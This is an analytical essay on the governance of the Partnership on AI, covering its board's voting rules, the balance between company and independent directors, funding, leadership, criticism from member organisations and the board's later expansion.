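Each director on PAI's board had one vote on the overall research framework and the admission of Partners, but no vote on the content of individual projects. The Partnership on AI sets out these powers on its governance page, where it also says its bylaws require equal numbers of for-profit and not-for-profit directors.

PAI says the limit on project decisions is meant to stop directors from dictating research results, including results that could hurt the founding companies' profits. But the limit also constrains the independent directors. If Carol Rose of the ACLU thought a PAI report was too lenient towards the industry, she could not use the board to make it more critical.

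The limit also does not cover the choice of subjects. The board approves the framework, so a company worried about a line of research would do better to keep it out of the framework than to fight over the findings later. With equal numbers, either group could also keep an applicant out by voting together. This power over admissions mattered less, because there is no sign that Partners elected directors, so a new Partner did not shift the board's balance.

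### What the bylaws leave open

These rules come from PAI's own summary, and PAI does not appear to publish its bylaws. PAI stated on its 2024 tax return that its governing documents are available "upon reasonable request". Without the early bylaws, it is unclear who could nominate or remove an independent director, how many directors had to attend a meeting, what happened after a tied vote and how large a majority could amend the bylaws. The removal rule matters most for independence, because a director whom the others can dismiss by a simple majority risks losing the seat by voting against them.

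On its 2024 Form 990, PAI had to state whether members or other outsiders could elect or appoint directors or had to approve the board's decisions, and to explain any "yes" answer. PAI explained several other answers on the form but not these, which implies that it answered no. If so, the directors chose their own successors, and even a company's nominee needed the board's approval, though that approval may have been a formality.

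PAI also gave no explanation under a question about unequal voting rights, so each director presumably had one vote in 2024. This is only weak evidence about 2017–2019, because PAI changed its bylaws in between, but it is consistent with PAI's early promise of equal votes and Horvitz's statement that the sitting board picked the first independent directors.

### Counting the votes

The table shows what the founding companies could have done alone. It assumes that all six voted together, that Google and DeepMind shared one vote, and that a motion needed a majority of the full board. The six-against-six row shows the board PAI announced in 2017. The other two rows come from its tax filings for 2018 and 2019, with the likely omissions in the 2019 filing restored.

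| Company directors | Independent directors | Votes needed | Could the companies pass a motion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7 | No, they would need one independent |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | Yes, if none of them defected |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | Yes, even if one of them defected |

Equal numbers gave each side a veto, which was more useful to whichever side preferred the existing arrangements. A company content with a PAI that only gave advice could vote against giving it more power.

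With six of the nine votes, the companies would also have held exactly two-thirds, a common threshold for amending bylaws. If PAI's bylaws set that threshold, the companies could have changed the equal-numbers rule during the months when the board was apparently breaking it. There is no evidence that they tried, and PAI still described the rule as binding years later.

Control of a vote also depended on which directors attended. PAI gave its legal home as the District of Columbia on its 2020 return and as California on its 2024 return. Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, the law in both places generally lets a majority of directors hold a meeting and a majority of those present decide. On a board of twelve, seven directors could therefore meet and four could carry a motion. If six company directors and one independent attended, the meeting would be valid and the companies would control it.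 The independents could prevent this by all staying away, since six directors were too few to meet. With only three independents, the companies could have met without them.

This assumes the companies voted as a bloc. They were competitors, and a standard that suited one might burden another. They would more likely have agreed about PAI itself, for example that it should not bind its members or call for bans on products that several of them sold. No minutes or vote tallies from those years appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether the board ever divided along these lines.

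### Money and the chair

The founders' multi-year grants delayed when a company could withhold money, but every for-profit Partner also makes an annual contribution once the board has admitted it. PAI's promise that funding comes without earmarks covers only "primary corporate funding", so it allows exceptions such as the diversity fellowship that DeepMind paid for. The annual report containing Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020) has a photograph of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, announcing that fellowship at PAI's meeting in London. DeepMind therefore got some publicity from its gift as well as a say in its purpose.

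The MacArthur Foundation, Eric Sears's employer, also kept funding PAI while he was a director. After its first grant in 2017, it gave PAI $5,000 in 2019, $800,000 in 2020 and $750,000 in 2022. The $5,000 grant supported an event at an AI conference, and the other three grants paid for general operations. The four grants totalled $2.56 million and were an important source of money from outside the technology industry. MacArthur gave another $750,000 in 2025, after Sears had left the board, so its support did not depend on his seat.

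Sears was vice chair under Horvitz, so an independent director and a company director held the two top posts. But the posts were not equal, because a chair normally runs the meetings and has a large say in the agenda, while a vice chair mostly stands in for the chair. Horvitz also spoke for the board at important moments, such as when he announced Terah Lyons's departure in the Partnership on AI's 2020 statement. If the chair had a casting vote, Horvitz, who represented Microsoft, could have decided a six-six tie. The promise of equal voting rights suggests that he did not have one.

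### The staff

PAI announced Lyons as its first executive director in October 2017. She had advised the US chief technology officer in the Obama White House and did not come from a founding company. Until then PAI had a board but almost no staff, so any work between meetings probably fell to directors and their employers. Her appointment gave PAI its own management. Directors were not supposed to decide the content of projects, so much of the practical control over what PAI published moved to her and her staff.

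The board could still dismiss her. By 2024, according to PAI's return for that year, it also set the chief executive's salary based on market data.

Lyons told Congress in 2018 that the working groups were also balanced, each with one co-chair from a for-profit Partner and one from a not-for-profit. Partners chose which groups to join. She acknowledged that Partners with equal places did not have equal capacity to take part. Civil society organisations found it hard to support work that was often voluntary, she said, and PAI was developing a programme to help them. A small charity usually cannot spare a researcher for months as easily as a large technology company can.

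### Complaints from member organisations

Some of the harshest criticism came from within PAI's membership. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had been a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab (a PAI Partner), described a dispute with PAI in an essay for The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic Partners to contribute to a statement for the Judicial Council of California. The statement concerned a bill that eliminated cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms to score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

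PAI's draft set out minimum requirements for using such algorithms responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using them at all. They thought the draft treated a question of justice as a technical problem that better data could fix, and that the presence of groups such as the ACLU lent it legitimacy. One colleague wrote in an internal email: "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

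This claim is wrong about votes, since Rose and other independents were directors, but it may be closer to the truth about influence over the draft. In December 2018, when the email was written, company directors may have outnumbered independent directors two to one. However, Ochigame does not mention the board's composition, and PAI's staff wrote the statement.

The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, made a similar complaint to a hedge fund executive, writing that "they water down stuff we try to say". He did not say who "they" were. Ito was also on the MacArthur Foundation's board until 2019, so even a trustee of one of PAI's main charitable funders could feel ignored by PAI.

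Ochigame also describes a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. If the account is accurate, at least one person who had represented a company at PAI shared some of the critics' doubts, which makes it harder to assume that the company representatives acted as a bloc.

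PAI changed the draft, and the final version noted that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame dismissed this as a "meek concession", easy to make because none of the major companies in PAI sold these tools. But the founders' lack of a product at stake also weakens the case that company interests shaped the draft. This objection doesn't affect Ochigame's broader argument that the industry generally prefers technical adjustments to legal bans. That argument concerns PAI's outlook, though, which independent directors could have shared.

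Access Now, an international digital rights group, announced on 13 October 2020 that it was leaving PAI after about a year as a Partner. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that PAI changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never support one.

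Part of the disappointment was probably inevitable. When Access Now joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards to match. PAI had said since its launch that it was not a regulator.

Lyons gave PAI's reply in an interview for VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said that changing industry practice takes a long time, that PAI had been running programmes for only two years and that it was starting to see incremental changes by its corporate members. One example was Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge. She also pointed to work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies and organisations involved, so that part of her answer is hard to check.

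On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always in the best position to take a stance. Its members were badly split, with Amazon and Microsoft among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans on it. A company veto could explain PAI's silence, but so could a failed attempt to find consensus. Access Now's letter does not mention the board, and neither Lyons nor VentureBeat reported a vote.

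VentureBeat also reported that more than half of PAI's Partners were by then nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, but this majority gave them no extra votes on the board. Lyons told the same reporter that PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies. This gap is more relevant to the board than the facial recognition dispute, because the board approves the research framework. Still, a young organisation leaves out many subjects, and there is no evidence that the board rejected a proposal to study this one.

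### A larger board

PAI later loosened the link between the founding companies and the for-profit seats. In an undated post, *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, it announced that the board would grow to 18 members over three years and that for-profit directors could come from any kind of company. Finlay was already chief executive and Horvitz was still chair, so the post dates from between October 2021 and October 2023. Late 2021 or 2022 is most likely, because the post refers to "the past five years" and PAI completed the expansion in 2024.

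A Nominations Committee chaired by Rose was to guide the expansion, so an independent director led the search for new directors, at least by then. PAI did not name the committee's other members or say whether the committee had existed when the first independent directors were replaced.

It is less clear whether the new bylaws still require equal numbers. In its post, PAI promises "a multistakeholder balance" between for-profit entities and public benefit entities, which include nonprofit, public and academic organisations. "Balance" could allow a board split ten to eight. But PAI had used the word to describe an exactly equal board in a May 2017 announcement, which survives as eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*.

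PAI's governance page still has the stricter wording, but the passage may be out of date. An older copy of the page listed Facebook among PAI's original funders. PAI has since changed the name there to Meta, but the paragraph on the board still refers to Facebook and to a seat shared by Google and DeepMind, even though the two merged their AI research in 2023.

The 2024 return lists 18 directors besides Finlay. Nine came from companies, if Ben Coppin represented DeepMind, Rohit Prasad represented Amazon, and OpenAI counts as for-profit. The other nine came from universities, foundations, advocacy groups, the BBC and similar organisations. PAI reported 19 voting members, so Finlay presumably had a vote too, which would give the non-company side ten votes to the companies' nine. The 2023 list on ProPublica has eight company directors and seven others, or eight others with Finlay. Whatever the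 exact rule, the two sides have stayed close to equal. They aren't exactly equal in both years, whether or not Finlay is counted, but a single vacancy could explain that.

By 2024, the founding companies' share of board seats had fallen from half to a third. All six still had a director, but the board had 18 members, so they needed the votes of at least four other directors for a majority. The other three company directors came from Intel, OpenAI and the bank Capital One.

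When the Partnership on AI announced the last six new directors in 2024, Horvitz and Sears were leaving the board. Natasha Crampton joined from Microsoft, so the company kept its place. The ACLU also kept a place, as Esha Bhandari joined and Rose was no longer listed. In the early years, only the companies had replaced departing directors with people from the same organisation.

The chair stayed with the founding companies for longer. On 4 October 2023, the Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Jerremy Holland of Apple would succeed Horvitz, with Jatin Aythora of the BBC and Joelle Pineau of Meta as vice chairs. People from founding companies therefore held two of the three leading posts, up from one of two under Horvitz and Sears. The same announcement called the board a group of "expert volunteer advisors", although its members are legally responsible for the organisation.

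In 2026 the Partnership on AI appointed Aythora to succeed Holland as chair. Aythora was the first chair since the launch who did not work for a founding company. The new vice chairs, AI Equity Lab founder Nicol Turner Lee and Prem Natarajan of Capital One, did not work for one either, although Natarajan had previously held Amazon's seat.
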